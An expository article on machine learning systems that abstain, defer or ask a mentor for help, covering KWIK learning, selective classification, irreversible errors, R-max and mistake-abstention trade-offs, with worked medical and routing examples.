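# Learning systems that know when to abstain or ask for help

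## Why a learner needs the option not to answer

Learning with abstention is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when it has almost no evidence. A learner that can abstain makes no prediction, or takes no action, in such cases. Theorists study how often it errs when it does answer and how many cases it leaves unanswered. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, traces the subject to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and abstentions. Later work extended it to agents that act over long periods and can ask a person what to do.

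Medical diagnosis is a convenient running example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 12 German breast-screening sites that used a program called Vara MG. The program tags the least suspicious mammograms "normal" and raises an alert if a radiologist passes one of the most suspicious ones as harmless. Everything in between gets no label. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* describes how an operator can set the two cut-offs. For example, the program can label 50% of examinations negative and 1% positive, mark the other 49% "unclassified", and leave those to radiologists. Its coverage, the share of cases on which it answers instead of abstaining, is then 51%.

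When a system abstains, the case may go unanswered. The system may instead send a query, which asks a mentor or labeller to show the right answer or choose the action, so that the learner can learn from the reply. It may also defer, which means handing the case to an expert whose decision counts as the system's decision.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three language models the same 200 partial or complete files on synthetic patients and let each model diagnose, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician. At least two of the models chose different actions on 137 files. One model, Qwen, asked for more evidence on half of the 50 complete files, although none remained. A test that offered only "answer" and "abstain" would have counted both these pointless requests and sensible referrals as abstentions. Referral also carries risks, because the expert can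 be wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a finding by Jabbour and colleagues that clinicians who learn that a model has abstained miss more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who have no model.

A simple rule is to abstain when the system's confidence falls below a cut-off. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a diagnostic agent, Decision2Care, that hands uncertain diagnoses to a clinician. Across 546 hospital admissions, it kept a wrong diagnosis with a confidence of 0.70 or more in only 4. This is a good record, but it doesn't guarantee similar results for other patients. Such a guarantee needs assumptions about where the cases come from and what the learner knows in advance.

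### Learning from a fixed source of cases

In a much simplified example, the diagnostic system sees one number per patient, a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and everyone at or above some unknown threshold has cancer. The hypothesis class is the set of candidate rules the learner searches, which here is all possible thresholds. A setting is realizable if the true rule belongs to that class. This is a strong assumption, because it fails if one patient can have cancer while another with the same score does not. No threshold is right for both.

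The standard account of learning from a fixed source is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant (1984) introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable*. The learner receives labelled cases, drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and must then label new cases from the same distribution. A class of rules is PAC learnable if, for any error ε and failure probability δ, some finite number of training cases ensures that the learner's error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition assumes realizability, meaning that some rule in the class makes no errors. The agnostic version drops that assumption and requires the learner's error rate to come within ε of that of the best rule in the class, however bad that rule is. For a finite class H, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in *Understanding Machine Learning* that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² training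 cases are enough for agnostic learning. With 1,000 rules, about 9,800 labelled cases bring the learner within five percentage points of the best rule with 99% probability.

For infinite classes, the number of rules is not a useful measure, so learning theory uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a threshold can be set to give any single score either label, but no threshold labels the lower of two scores cancer and the higher one healthy. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

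### Learning case by case

A diagnostic system keeps learning while it is in use. In online learning, cases arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each answer, sees the correct one and adjusts. The theory usually makes no assumption about how the cases arise and lets an adversary choose them. Hospitals seldom face such an adversary, but a result that holds against one also holds when the system's own decisions influence which patients it sees next.

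In the realizable case, where the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class H, the natural guarantee is a mistake bound, a limit on the total number of errors over a sequence of any length. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analysed the halving algorithm, which has such a bound. The algorithm keeps the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with all observations so far, and predicts with the majority. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses but never the true rule, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, or 9 for 1,000 hypotheses.

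The Littlestone dimension generalizes this count. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every learner while some rule in the class still fits all the answers, and it equals the best achievable mistake bound. For thresholds it is infinite. The adversary presents a score of 0.5 and contradicts whatever the learner says. If the contradiction puts the threshold below 0.5, the next score is 0.25, and otherwise it is 0.75. Some threshold always fits the answers so far, so the adversary can continue forever. Thresholds are one of the simplest classes and are easy to learn from a fixed distribution, but no learner can bound its mistakes on them against an adversary. Much of the work on abstention looks for guarantees between these two extremes.

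When no rule in the class is perfect, theorists replace the mistake bound with regret, which measures how much worse the learner does than a stated comparison policy. In classification the comparison is usually the best single rule in hindsight:

regret = (learner's mistakes over T cases) − (mistakes of the best rule in H over the same T cases).

The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the excess error per case falls to zero. A deterministic learner can fail to achieve this even when the class contains only two rules, "always healthy" and "always cancer". If an adversary contradicts every prediction, the learner errs T times while the better rule errs at most T/2 times, so the regret is at least T/2. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit this observation to Cover. The usual remedy, which they describe, is for the learner to randomize its predictions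 and for the adversary to fix each answer before seeing the random outcome. The expected regret is then at most √(2T ln|H|) for a finite class H.

Bayesian learners represent uncertainty by weighting hypotheses instead of keeping a list of those not yet ruled out. The initial weights are called the prior. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior. Suppose two hypotheses about a drug start with weight 1/2 each, and one gives a patient a 90% chance of recovery while the other gives 30%. One recovery moves the weights to 3/4 and 1/4. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, however strong the evidence for it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write that this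 approach requires a prior that contains the true model of the world or an approximation to it, and a posterior that is feasible to compute or approximate. A finite list of possible environments meets both requirements, but in many real settings no such list exists.

### Why a low average is not enough

All of these guarantees count every error equally. With 1,000 candidate rules, the regret bound above allows about 372 excess mistakes in the first 10,000 cases, a rate of 3.7%, and about 3,717 in the first million, a rate of 0.37%. The learner is a success by the usual standard because this rate falls toward zero, even though the number of mistakes can keep growing. Now suppose that each of these mistakes independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a patient. If the learner makes as many as the bound permits, the chance that none of them kills a patient is 69% over 10,000 cases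 and 2.4% over a million.

PAC guarantees are even weaker in this respect, since a constant error rate of 5% means 50,000 wrong answers in a million. A mistake bound at least caps the total, but it does not limit the harm from any one mistake and, as Littlestone pointed out, does not determine how early the mistakes will come. A system might work flawlessly for years on familiar patients and make its first error on an unfamiliar one.

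The German screening data show the same tension at much lower error rates. The program tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI-supported group as normal. Radiologists could still read those images and send women for further tests. Doctors confirmed cancer in 20 of these women, roughly one in 7,700. If the tags had been final, the screening would have missed all 20. Yet when Eisemann and colleagues modelled a service in which nobody reads the "normal" images, its cancer detection rate was 16.7% above that of the control group. A hospital manager could reasonably choose that service for its higher overall detection rate, even though some women's cancers might be found too late to cure.

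An irreparable error is a mistake that no later good performance can make up for. Where such errors are possible, Plaut, Zhu and Russell propose a different target. They treat the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiply the payoffs to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. They then ask for subconstant regret, which means that the total gap between the learner's chance of survival and the comparison policy's, not just the gap per step, must shrink to zero as the planned run gets longer.

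### The Heaven or Hell problem

A learner that can find things out only by trying them cannot reach that target. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell beforehand which is which.

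To prove this, suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and each step in Hell gives 0, and imagine two worlds that differ only in which action leads where. The agent has seen nothing before its first move, so it must choose the same way in both worlds. Say it picks the left-hand action with probability p. Over T steps, its expected reward is pT in the world where left leads to Heaven and (1 − p)T in the other, and the smaller of these is at most T/2. An agent that knew which action led to Heaven would collect T, so in one of the two worlds regret is at least T/2, which grows in proportion to the length of the run. More computing power or a better exploration scheme doesn't help, because the only informative experiment is the irreversible choice itself. A Bayesian agent with equal weights on the two worlds learns which one it is in immediately after acting, when it can no longer use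 the knowledge. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a related result that if an agent cannot learn about its true reward function, no policy can guarantee more than half of the attainable value. The problem arises when the agent must make an irreversible decision early on.

The option to do nothing helps this kind of agent only if it is combined with something else. An agent that always does nothing avoids Hell, but it also gives up Heaven and learns nothing.

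Much of the theory assumes that errors are recoverable, either because someone periodically resets the agent to its starting point or because the agent can always get from any state to any other. A subtler version of this assumption is to judge the agent only against the best it could do from its current state. By that measure, an agent trapped where every action is equally bad performs perfectly from then on.

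Another approach is to give the agent prior knowledge. The designer may tell it exactly which actions are forbidden, or supply a policy already known to be safe. This requires somebody to have that knowledge, and it covers only the dangers the designer foresaw.

The remaining solution is help from a mentor, a person or trusted policy that a sequential agent can ask to choose or demonstrate an action. If the mentor knows which action leads to Heaven, the agent can ask once and never has to try the other. Regret is then usually measured against the mentor, who need not be perfect. The hard part is deciding when to ask, because an agent that always asks is safe but useless. In the real world, an agent will hardly ever meet exactly the same situation twice, so it needs a justification for applying an old answer to a new case.

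### Five frameworks compared

Five frameworks give a learner the option not to answer. In knows-what-it-knows learning (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008, *Knows What It Knows*), the learner may never give an inaccurate answer and may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes selective classification as trading errors against coverage under a single distribution. Learning to defer adds a fallible expert to selective classification. The other two, the mentor frameworks, concern agents whose actions can change what happens next.

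| Framework | Where inputs come from | What triggers abstention | Who supplies the answer | What is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows-what-it-knows learning | An adversary | The data do not yet settle an accurate answer | The environment, which reveals a label, possibly a noisy one | The number of abstentions, and the probability of any inaccurate answer |
| Selective classification | One fixed distribution | Confidence below a cut-off, or another selection rule | Nobody | The error rate among answered cases, at a given coverage |
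| Learning to defer | One fixed distribution | The expert looks likelier to be right on this case | The expert, who may be wrong | The error or cost of system and expert together |
| Pessimistic Bayesian agents | An environment that responds to actions | The worst plausible outlook for acting alone is poorer than the outlook under the mentor | The mentor, who takes over the action | The long-run shortfall against the mentor, and the chance of certain unprecedented events |
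| Asking in unfamiliar situations | An adversary, or an environment that responds to actions | The situation is too far from relevant earlier queries | The mentor, who demonstrates an action | Regret against the mentor, and the number of queries |

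## Saying "I don't know" when the surviving hypotheses disagree

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is stricter about errors than the other four frameworks. Strehl and Littman coined the term in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, while studying agents that build a model of their surroundings and must decide when to trust it. Li and colleagues gave it a general definition and began a catalogue of problems that a KWIK learner can solve.

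### The protocol

At the start of a run, the learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks a target rule from H and keeps it hidden. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The environment picks an input. As in online learning, it may pick the worst possible one, given everything that has happened so far.
2. The learner either predicts an output or replies "I don't know".
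3. If the learner predicts, the prediction must lie within ε of the true output. A single prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
4. If the learner replies "I don't know", it observes the true output or a noisy version of it. After a prediction it observes nothing.

A KWIK algorithm's probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and it may reply "I don't know" at most B(ε, δ) times, however long the run lasts. Ideally, B is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H, such as the number of variables.

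Each "I don't know" is therefore both an abstention and a query, and it is the learner's only source of information. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer to every case. The KWIK rule suits problems where a confident answer ends the inquiry. If a diagnostic program clears a patient, for example, nobody may ever do the biopsy that would reveal a mistake. A KWIK learner has to be right before it stops asking, because it may not be able to correct a bad answer later.

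The 2017 paper *Online Learning with Abstention* relates KWIK to a more general problem in which errors and abstentions are both penalized. It treats KWIK as the case with an infinite penalty for errors and a finite penalty for abstentions, apart from a difference in when the learner sees labels. If some errors are acceptable, a KWIK learner can be turned into an ordinary online learner by making it guess whenever it would have abstained. The bound on abstentions then becomes a bound on mistakes. In the other direction, some classes that an online learner can learn with few mistakes require exponentially many abstentions from a KWIK learner.

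### Working out what the data leave open

Li and colleagues introduce KWIK with an example in which an agent travels repeatedly through a small network and tries to find the lowest-cost route. Each edge has a list of three numbers, which the agent knows. The cost of crossing an edge is a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights are [1, 2, 0], but the agent doesn't know them. An edge with the numbers [1, 1, 1] costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and an edge with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The agent observes the cost of every edge it crosses.

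There are three routes. Each includes four [1, 1, 1] edges, which cost 12 together, and they differ in the rest:

| Route | Remaining edges | True cost | Cost if the weights were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

On its first trip the agent takes the middle route, which has the fewest edges. It learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A standard regression algorithm could now settle on the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit both observations perfectly. With those weights the middle route has the lowest predicted cost, so the agent takes it again. It observes the same costs, which still fit its wrong estimate, so it never discovers that the top route has a lower cost.

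A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the observations. The list [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The [0, 0, 0] edge is free, so the bottom route costs 12 + 2 + 0 = 14. But no combination of the two observed lists gives [0, 0, 1]. The weights [1, 2 − c, c] fit the observations for every value of c, and c is the cost of the [0, 0, 1] edge, so the learner has to reply "I don't know".

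After that reply, the agent still has to choose a route. Li and colleagues have it temporarily assume that the unknown edge is free, which gives the top route the lowest apparent cost, 12. The agent tries that route on the second trip, observes that the edge is free, and can now solve for all three weights. When each edge is described by d numbers, every trip either follows an optimal route or reveals an edge cost that the agent could not have deduced. The agent can discover at most d such costs, so it takes a suboptimal route at most d times.

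### Enumerating a finite class

If there are finitely many possible inputs and no noise, a learner can memorize the labels. It abstains on each new input, stores the label, and repeats it when the same input returns. It abstains at most once per possible input, but if inputs rarely repeat, it still abstains most of the time.

The enumeration algorithm does better when the hypothesis class is small. Like the halving algorithm, it keeps the version space, but it answers only when all the surviving hypotheses agree. Otherwise it abstains, receives the label and discards every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, and the true one always survives, so the algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It doesn't need labels for the cases it answers, because all the survivors made the same correct prediction and the label would not eliminate any of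 them.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out but doesn't know who they are. With 20 patrons, there are 20 × 19 = 380 hypotheses and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible groups of guests. Memorizing the outcome for each group could take more than a million abstentions, while the enumeration algorithm abstains at most 379 times.

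If all 20 patrons come on the first night, the algorithm can predict peace, because the peacemaker must be among them. If only Anna comes, there is a fight in the 19 of the 380 hypotheses where she is the instigator, and peace in the other 361. The halving algorithm would predict peace because 95% of the hypotheses do, and it would make at most 8 mistakes over any number of nights. The enumeration algorithm abstains. If the evening passes without a fight, it deletes the 19 hypotheses in which Anna is the instigator. The bound of 379 is pessimistic here, since whenever the hypotheses disagree about the first night, the outcome eliminates at least 19 of them.

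When the surviving hypotheses all agree, their answer is guaranteed to be right only if the true rule is in the hypothesis class. Selective classification uses a similar test of disagreement, but for inputs drawn from one fixed distribution.

A KWIK learner can also handle some infinite classes. Suppose a transmitter is hidden on a flat map, and the learner must predict its distance from whatever location the environment names. The learner abstains on the first location and is told the distance, which places the transmitter on a circle. A second abstention gives another circle, and the two circles generally cross at two points. The learner doesn't yet know which point is the transmitter's location, but it can predict the distance from any location on the straight line through the first two, because both points are equally far from every location on that line. The first location off the line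 requires a third abstention, and the distance from there shows which point is correct. If an adversary named only locations on the line, the learner might never find the transmitter, but it would still predict every later distance correctly.

### When the observations are noisy

With noise, a single observation no longer rules anything out. The simplest example is a coin with an unknown probability p of landing heads. The learner must estimate p to within ε, and after each "I don't know" it sees one toss. It abstains for a fixed number of tosses and then reports the share of heads for the rest of the run. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, the number of abstentions it needs is

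B(ε, δ) = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05 this is about 738 tosses. Lowering δ to 0.001 for greater confidence only raises the number to 1,521. Lowering ε to 0.01 for greater accuracy, with δ still at 0.05, raises it to about 18,445.

The learner has to get the probability right but doesn't have to predict the next toss. Once it has established that a drug helps 50% of patients, it has nothing left to learn in this framework, even though it can't tell whether the next patient will recover. KWIK learners abstain because they lack data, and more data would not remove the randomness in the outcomes.

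Noise is harder to handle when each input is different. In the route problem with exact costs, a learner with d unknown weights abstains at most d times. Strehl and Littman solved the version where each observation is the weighted sum plus random noise. Their algorithm computes two numbers for every new input.

One number measures how strongly the noise in the old observations could affect the new prediction. The algorithm writes the new input as a combination of earlier inputs, with coefficients as small as possible, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. If the earlier data consist of 100 copies of the new input, each coefficient is 1/100 and the result is 0.1, because the noise mostly averages out. With one copy, the result is 1. The other number measures how far the new input points in directions that the earlier data hardly cover. In the route problem, [0,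 0, 1] has a component of length 0.71 at right angles to both [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0], and repeating the middle route a thousand times would not shrink that component.

If both numbers are below preset cut-offs, the algorithm predicts with the weights that give the smallest total squared error on its data. Otherwise it abstains, receives the noisy output and adds it to the data.

To show that these predictions are accurate, Strehl and Littman argue by contradiction. If the fitted weights gave a prediction that was off by more than ε even though both numbers were small, those weights would also be far off on the earlier inputs taken together, because the new input is nearly a combination of those inputs. The true weights would then, with high probability, fit the earlier data better, which is impossible because the algorithm picked the weights with the best fit.

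This argument depends on the assumption of linearity, which justifies applying old observations to an input the learner has never seen. Without it, the two numbers would not indicate accuracy. Noise also raises the bound steeply, from d to roughly d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of weights multiplies it by about 8 and halving ε multiplies it by about 16. Li and colleagues knew of no general way to convert a noise-free KWIK algorithm into one that tolerates noise, and they had no bound for the hidden transmitter with noisy distances.

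### Building large learners from small ones

Li and colleagues had no counterpart of the VC or Littlestone dimension for KWIK, although *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) later gave an optimal algorithm for a related setting that also permits some mistakes. Instead, they showed how to combine KWIK learners for simple classes into learners for complicated ones. In the table, Bᵢ is the bound for the i-th of k learners.

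| Rule | What it combines | When the combined learner abstains | Bound on abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | k classes, one of which contains the true rule, without noise | One learner abstains, or two disagree | Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ) + k − 1 |
| Input partition | Rules for k separate groups of inputs | The learner for that group abstains | Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k) |
| Cross-product | Rules for k parts of one input and output | Any of the k learners abstains | Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k) |
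| Noisy union | k classes, one of which contains the true rule, with random yes-or-no outcomes | One learner abstains, or two predictions differ too much | Σ Bᵢ(ε/4, δ/(k+1)), plus a term of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) |

The union rule applies the logic of enumeration to whole classes of hypotheses. Suppose the true rule is either the distance from an unknown point on a line or a straight-line formula, y = mx + b, and each class has its own learner. Both learners abstain on the inputs 2 and 8 and receive the outputs 2 and 4. These outputs fix the distance learner's point at 4 and the formula learner's line at y = x/3 + 4/3. For the input 1, the learners predict 3 and 5/3, so the combined learner abstains. The correct output is 3, so it permanently drops the formula learner. It has abstained three times in total, within the bound of five.

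This works only because the definition of KWIK requires the bound on abstentions to hold even if the true rule lies outside the learner's class. The answers need not be accurate in that case. Without this bound, a learner searching the wrong class could abstain forever and keep the combined learner from ever answering.

Input partition is useful when data on one kind of case doesn't help with predictions about another. Suppose a diagnostic system has to estimate the recovery rate for each of 50 conditions to within 0.05, with at most a 5% chance that any of the estimates is wrong. It runs 50 coin learners, one per condition. If each had a 5% chance of failure, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 92%. The rule therefore gives each learner a failure probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001, which raises the requirement from 738 patients per condition to 1,521,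 or 76,050 in total. A large hospital might see enough patients with a common condition, but the system could keep abstaining on a rare one for decades.

The cross-product rule has the same bound, but it sends every case to all k learners, each of which predicts one part of the answer. The combined learner can't give a complete answer until every learner can predict its part.

The noisy union is the most complicated of the four rules. Suppose two learners estimate the probability of an event, and the combined estimate must be within ε = 0.05 of the truth. Each learner works to an accuracy of ε/4 = 0.0125. If their predictions differ by at most 0.05, the combined learner reports the average. One of the two predictions is within 0.0125 of the truth, and the average is at most 0.025 from that prediction, so the total error is at most 0.0375.

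If the predictions are further apart, say 0.50 and 0.56, the combined learner abstains and observes whether the event happens. One outcome can't refute either estimate, so the algorithm adds up each learner's squared errors over all the cases where the two disagreed. After enough of these cases, it removes the learner with the larger total. With δ also at 0.05, the worst case takes about 13,100 disagreements. But if the predictions always differ by 0.5, the same inequality requires only about 131.

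### How KWIK explains exploration

These rules came out of an attempt to explain why certain reinforcement learning algorithms work. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward by acting. Its standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, in which taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities has to divide its time between learning them and using what it already knows.

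Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) proposed the R-max algorithm six years before the general definition of KWIK. The algorithm marks each combination of state and action as known or unknown, and all of them start out unknown. In the agent's model, an unknown action earns the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where every further action earns it too. The agent computes the best policy in this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action often enough in a given state, it marks that combination as known, replaces the fictitious outcome with the frequencies it has observed, and computes a new policy.

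The agent never explicitly decides to explore. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, over a long enough stretch of steps, it either earns close to the best achievable average reward or has a substantial chance of reaching something unknown. The predicted reward of the best policy in the fictitious model is at least as high as what the best policy earns in the real environment, and the prediction can be wrong only in the unknown parts, where the model is fictitious. If the agent rarely reaches those parts, it earns about as much as predicted. If it reaches them often, it learns, and this must eventually end because there are only finitely many combinations to learn.

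In KWIK terms, R-max runs a separate coin learner for each transition probability, combines the learners by input partition, and assumes maximal reward wherever a learner outputs "I don't know." Li and colleagues point out that most of the efficient reinforcement learning algorithms of the time had the same structure. Their version of R-max needs on the order of (n²m/ε²) ln(nm/δ) abstentions for n states and m actions, which is polynomial in n, m, 1/ε and 1/δ.

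A polynomial bound can still be enormous. Brafman and Tennenholtz require at least (4NTR/ε)³ trials of an action before it counts as known, where N is the number of states, R is the highest reward, and T is roughly how long the best policy takes to approach its long-run average. For N = T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 64 billion trials of each action in each state. The theorem shows that learning time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the environment, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how long learning takes.

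Separating the learner from the agent lets a designer replace the coin learners with something better suited to the problem. Strehl and Littman did this for environments with continuous states, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. Counting visits is useless there because the agent practically never returns to exactly the same state. They assumed that the next state depends linearly on known features of the current state and action, plus noise, and ran one regression for each component of the state. If any regression abstains on an action, the agent treats that action as unknown and assigns it the maximum value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting agent behaves nearly optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps.

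Li and colleagues also built a four-level learner for environments whose state has several components, such as a delivery robot's location, battery level and load. Coin learners at the bottom estimate individual probabilities, and input partition joins them across different circumstances. A cross-product learner predicts all the components together. If the designer doesn't know which components influence which, a noisy union at the top tests the possible patterns of influence against each other. With k candidate patterns, the number of abstentions this top level needs grows roughly as k log k, compared with k² for an earlier algorithm for the same problem.

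All of these agents assume the best about what they don't know. This works well in the route problem, where the worst outcome is one overpriced trip, but badly when a mistake can't be undone. In the Heaven or Hell problem, R-max would mark both actions as unknown, assume that each earns the maximum reward, and pick one. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a similar case, in which every action but one leads to a state of very low value, and conclude that no learner without prior knowledge can be expected to guess correctly. They therefore judge a policy by what it earns from the worst starting state, and consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which every state can be reached from every other.

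The definition of KWIK doesn't require this optimism. It limits how often the learner can say "I don't know", but the agent can get the missing label either by trying the action itself or by asking someone who already knows what the action does.

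## What it costs never to be wrong

A KWIK learner avoids errors by abstaining, and for some very simple classes of rules it has to abstain on almost every input. One such class is conjunctions, which are true when every condition on a list is true.

### Why conjunctions are hard

Suppose a clinic runs 20 tests on every patient, each with a positive or negative result. A disease is present exactly when certain tests are positive and certain others negative, and the remaining tests are irrelevant. The learner has to find out which results matter.

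An online learner that may make mistakes can start with a list of all 40 possible conditions on 20 tests, such as "test 1 positive" and "test 1 negative". It predicts disease only if a patient meets every condition on the list. Nobody can meet all 40, so at first it predicts that everyone is healthy. When it misses a sick patient, it crosses off the conditions that the patient didn't meet. The first sick patient removes 20 conditions, and each later mistake removes at least one more. The conditions in the true rule always stay on the list, so the learner never predicts disease in a healthy patient. It makes at most 21 mistakes, or n + 1 for n tests.

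A KWIK learner can't assume that patients are healthy. The true rule might specify all 20 results, in which case only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations means disease. If each patient arrives with a new combination and turns out to be healthy, the next combination could still be the one that means disease, so the learner has to abstain again. It abstains on 1,048,575 patients before only one combination is left. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum make the same point in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), using rules that each pick out a single input. An online learner learns such a rule after one mistake, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times.

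Li and colleagues give a smaller lower bound for conjunctions, on the order of 2^(n/2). Even rules that can only require positive results force that many abstentions. If we sort the 20 tests into 10 pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns with exactly one positive result in each pair. For each pattern, some rule fits it and none of the others. If the patients with these patterns are all healthy, a KWIK learner abstains on all 1,024.

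This can happen without a malicious adversary. When a disease is rare, nearly every patient is healthy, and each one reveals very little about the rule. The online learner manages because it learns from the few sick patients it misses.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many abstentions a learner can avoid if it may make up to k mistakes. Their learner sees the correct answer in every round, even when it makes a prediction. Setting k = 0 gives KWIK for yes-or-no questions without noise.

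For k = 1, their algorithm counts how many surviving hypotheses give each answer. If the minority contains fewer than √|H| hypotheses, it predicts the majority's answer, and otherwise it abstains. With 1,000 hypotheses the cut-off is about 31.6, so each abstention eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, and the learner can abstain at most 31 times before its mistake. The mistake leaves at most 31 hypotheses, because only the minority survives it. The learner then switches to the enumeration algorithm, which abstains at most 30 more times. This gives at most 61 abstentions in total, compared with 999 for a learner that may never make a mistake. Adjusting the cut-off as hypotheses are eliminated lowers the maximum to about √(2|H|), or 45.

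Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, you have to go up one floor at a time from the bottom. With two, you can take larger steps until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors you skipped. A learner that may make k mistakes is like someone with k + 1 eggs, and it needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.

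This formula is convenient but loose. For 1,000 hypotheses and k = 9, it gives an upper bound of 19 abstentions, but the halving algorithm never abstains and makes at most 9 mistakes.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri give an exact measure of the trade-off. Their extended Littlestone dimension applies when some rule in a class H fits all the answers and the learner may make at most k mistakes. It is the largest total of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner that stays within that limit. When k = 0, it is the worst-case number of abstentions for the best KWIK learner, which is the dimension Li and colleagues lacked, at least for noise-free yes-or-no questions. When k equals the ordinary Littlestone dimension, the two dimensions are equal.

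For each disputed input, the optimal algorithm computes the worst total that could follow each of its three possible replies (yes, no and "I don't know") and gives the reply whose worst total is smallest.

A counting argument limits this total for any finite class. Let F(t, k) be the smallest number of hypotheses with which an adversary can force t mistakes or abstentions when the learner has k mistakes left. If the learner abstains, the adversary gives one of the two answers, and the hypotheses that agree with it must be enough to force t − 1 more such rounds. If the learner predicts that answer, the adversary gives the opposite one. The hypotheses on the opposite side must then force t − 1 more rounds on a learner with only k − 1 mistakes left. The adversary needs both groups, so

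F(t, k) = F(t − 1, k) + F(t − 1, k − 1).

If the learner has no mistakes left, one hypothesis on the opposite side is enough to make a prediction unsafe, so the last term is 1. This gives F(t, 0) = t + 1 and F(t, 1) = 1 + t(t + 1)/2. With one mistake allowed, forcing 44 rounds takes 991 hypotheses and forcing 45 takes 1,036, so the limit for a class of 1,000 is 44 rounds.

| Mistakes permitted | Abstentions, by the formula of Sayedi and colleagues | Mistakes and abstentions together, by the counting argument |
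|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 |

The numbers in the last column are exact for a class of 1,000 thresholds, and no other class of that size is harder. For the infinite class of all thresholds, the total has no limit, no matter how many mistakes the learner is allowed.

The first permitted mistake reduces the number of abstentions by far the most. In the worst case, a learner that never errs abstains 999 times, while a learner that may err once makes one mistake and abstains 43 times. Permitting that mistake therefore gives a better worst case if a mistake is less bad than 956 abstentions. If a mistake is only as bad as 10 abstentions, permitting two mistakes is best.

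This calculation does not work for irreparable errors, because no number of saved abstentions can offset them. The one-mistake algorithm also does not take into account how much harm a wrong guess would do. On the night when only Anna comes to the bar, 19 hypotheses predict a fight, just under the cut-off of √380 (about 19.5), so the algorithm predicts peace, and it would do so even if a fight were likely to kill someone.

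### Rules with many variables

Allowing a few mistakes helps less when a rule can depend on many variables, because the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of variables. For example, a disjunction is a rule that holds when at least one condition on a list holds, and with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. The bound is then about 1.6 quadrillion abstentions if one mistake is allowed and 10,240 if nine are. An algorithm that counts the surviving hypotheses one by one would also take far too long.

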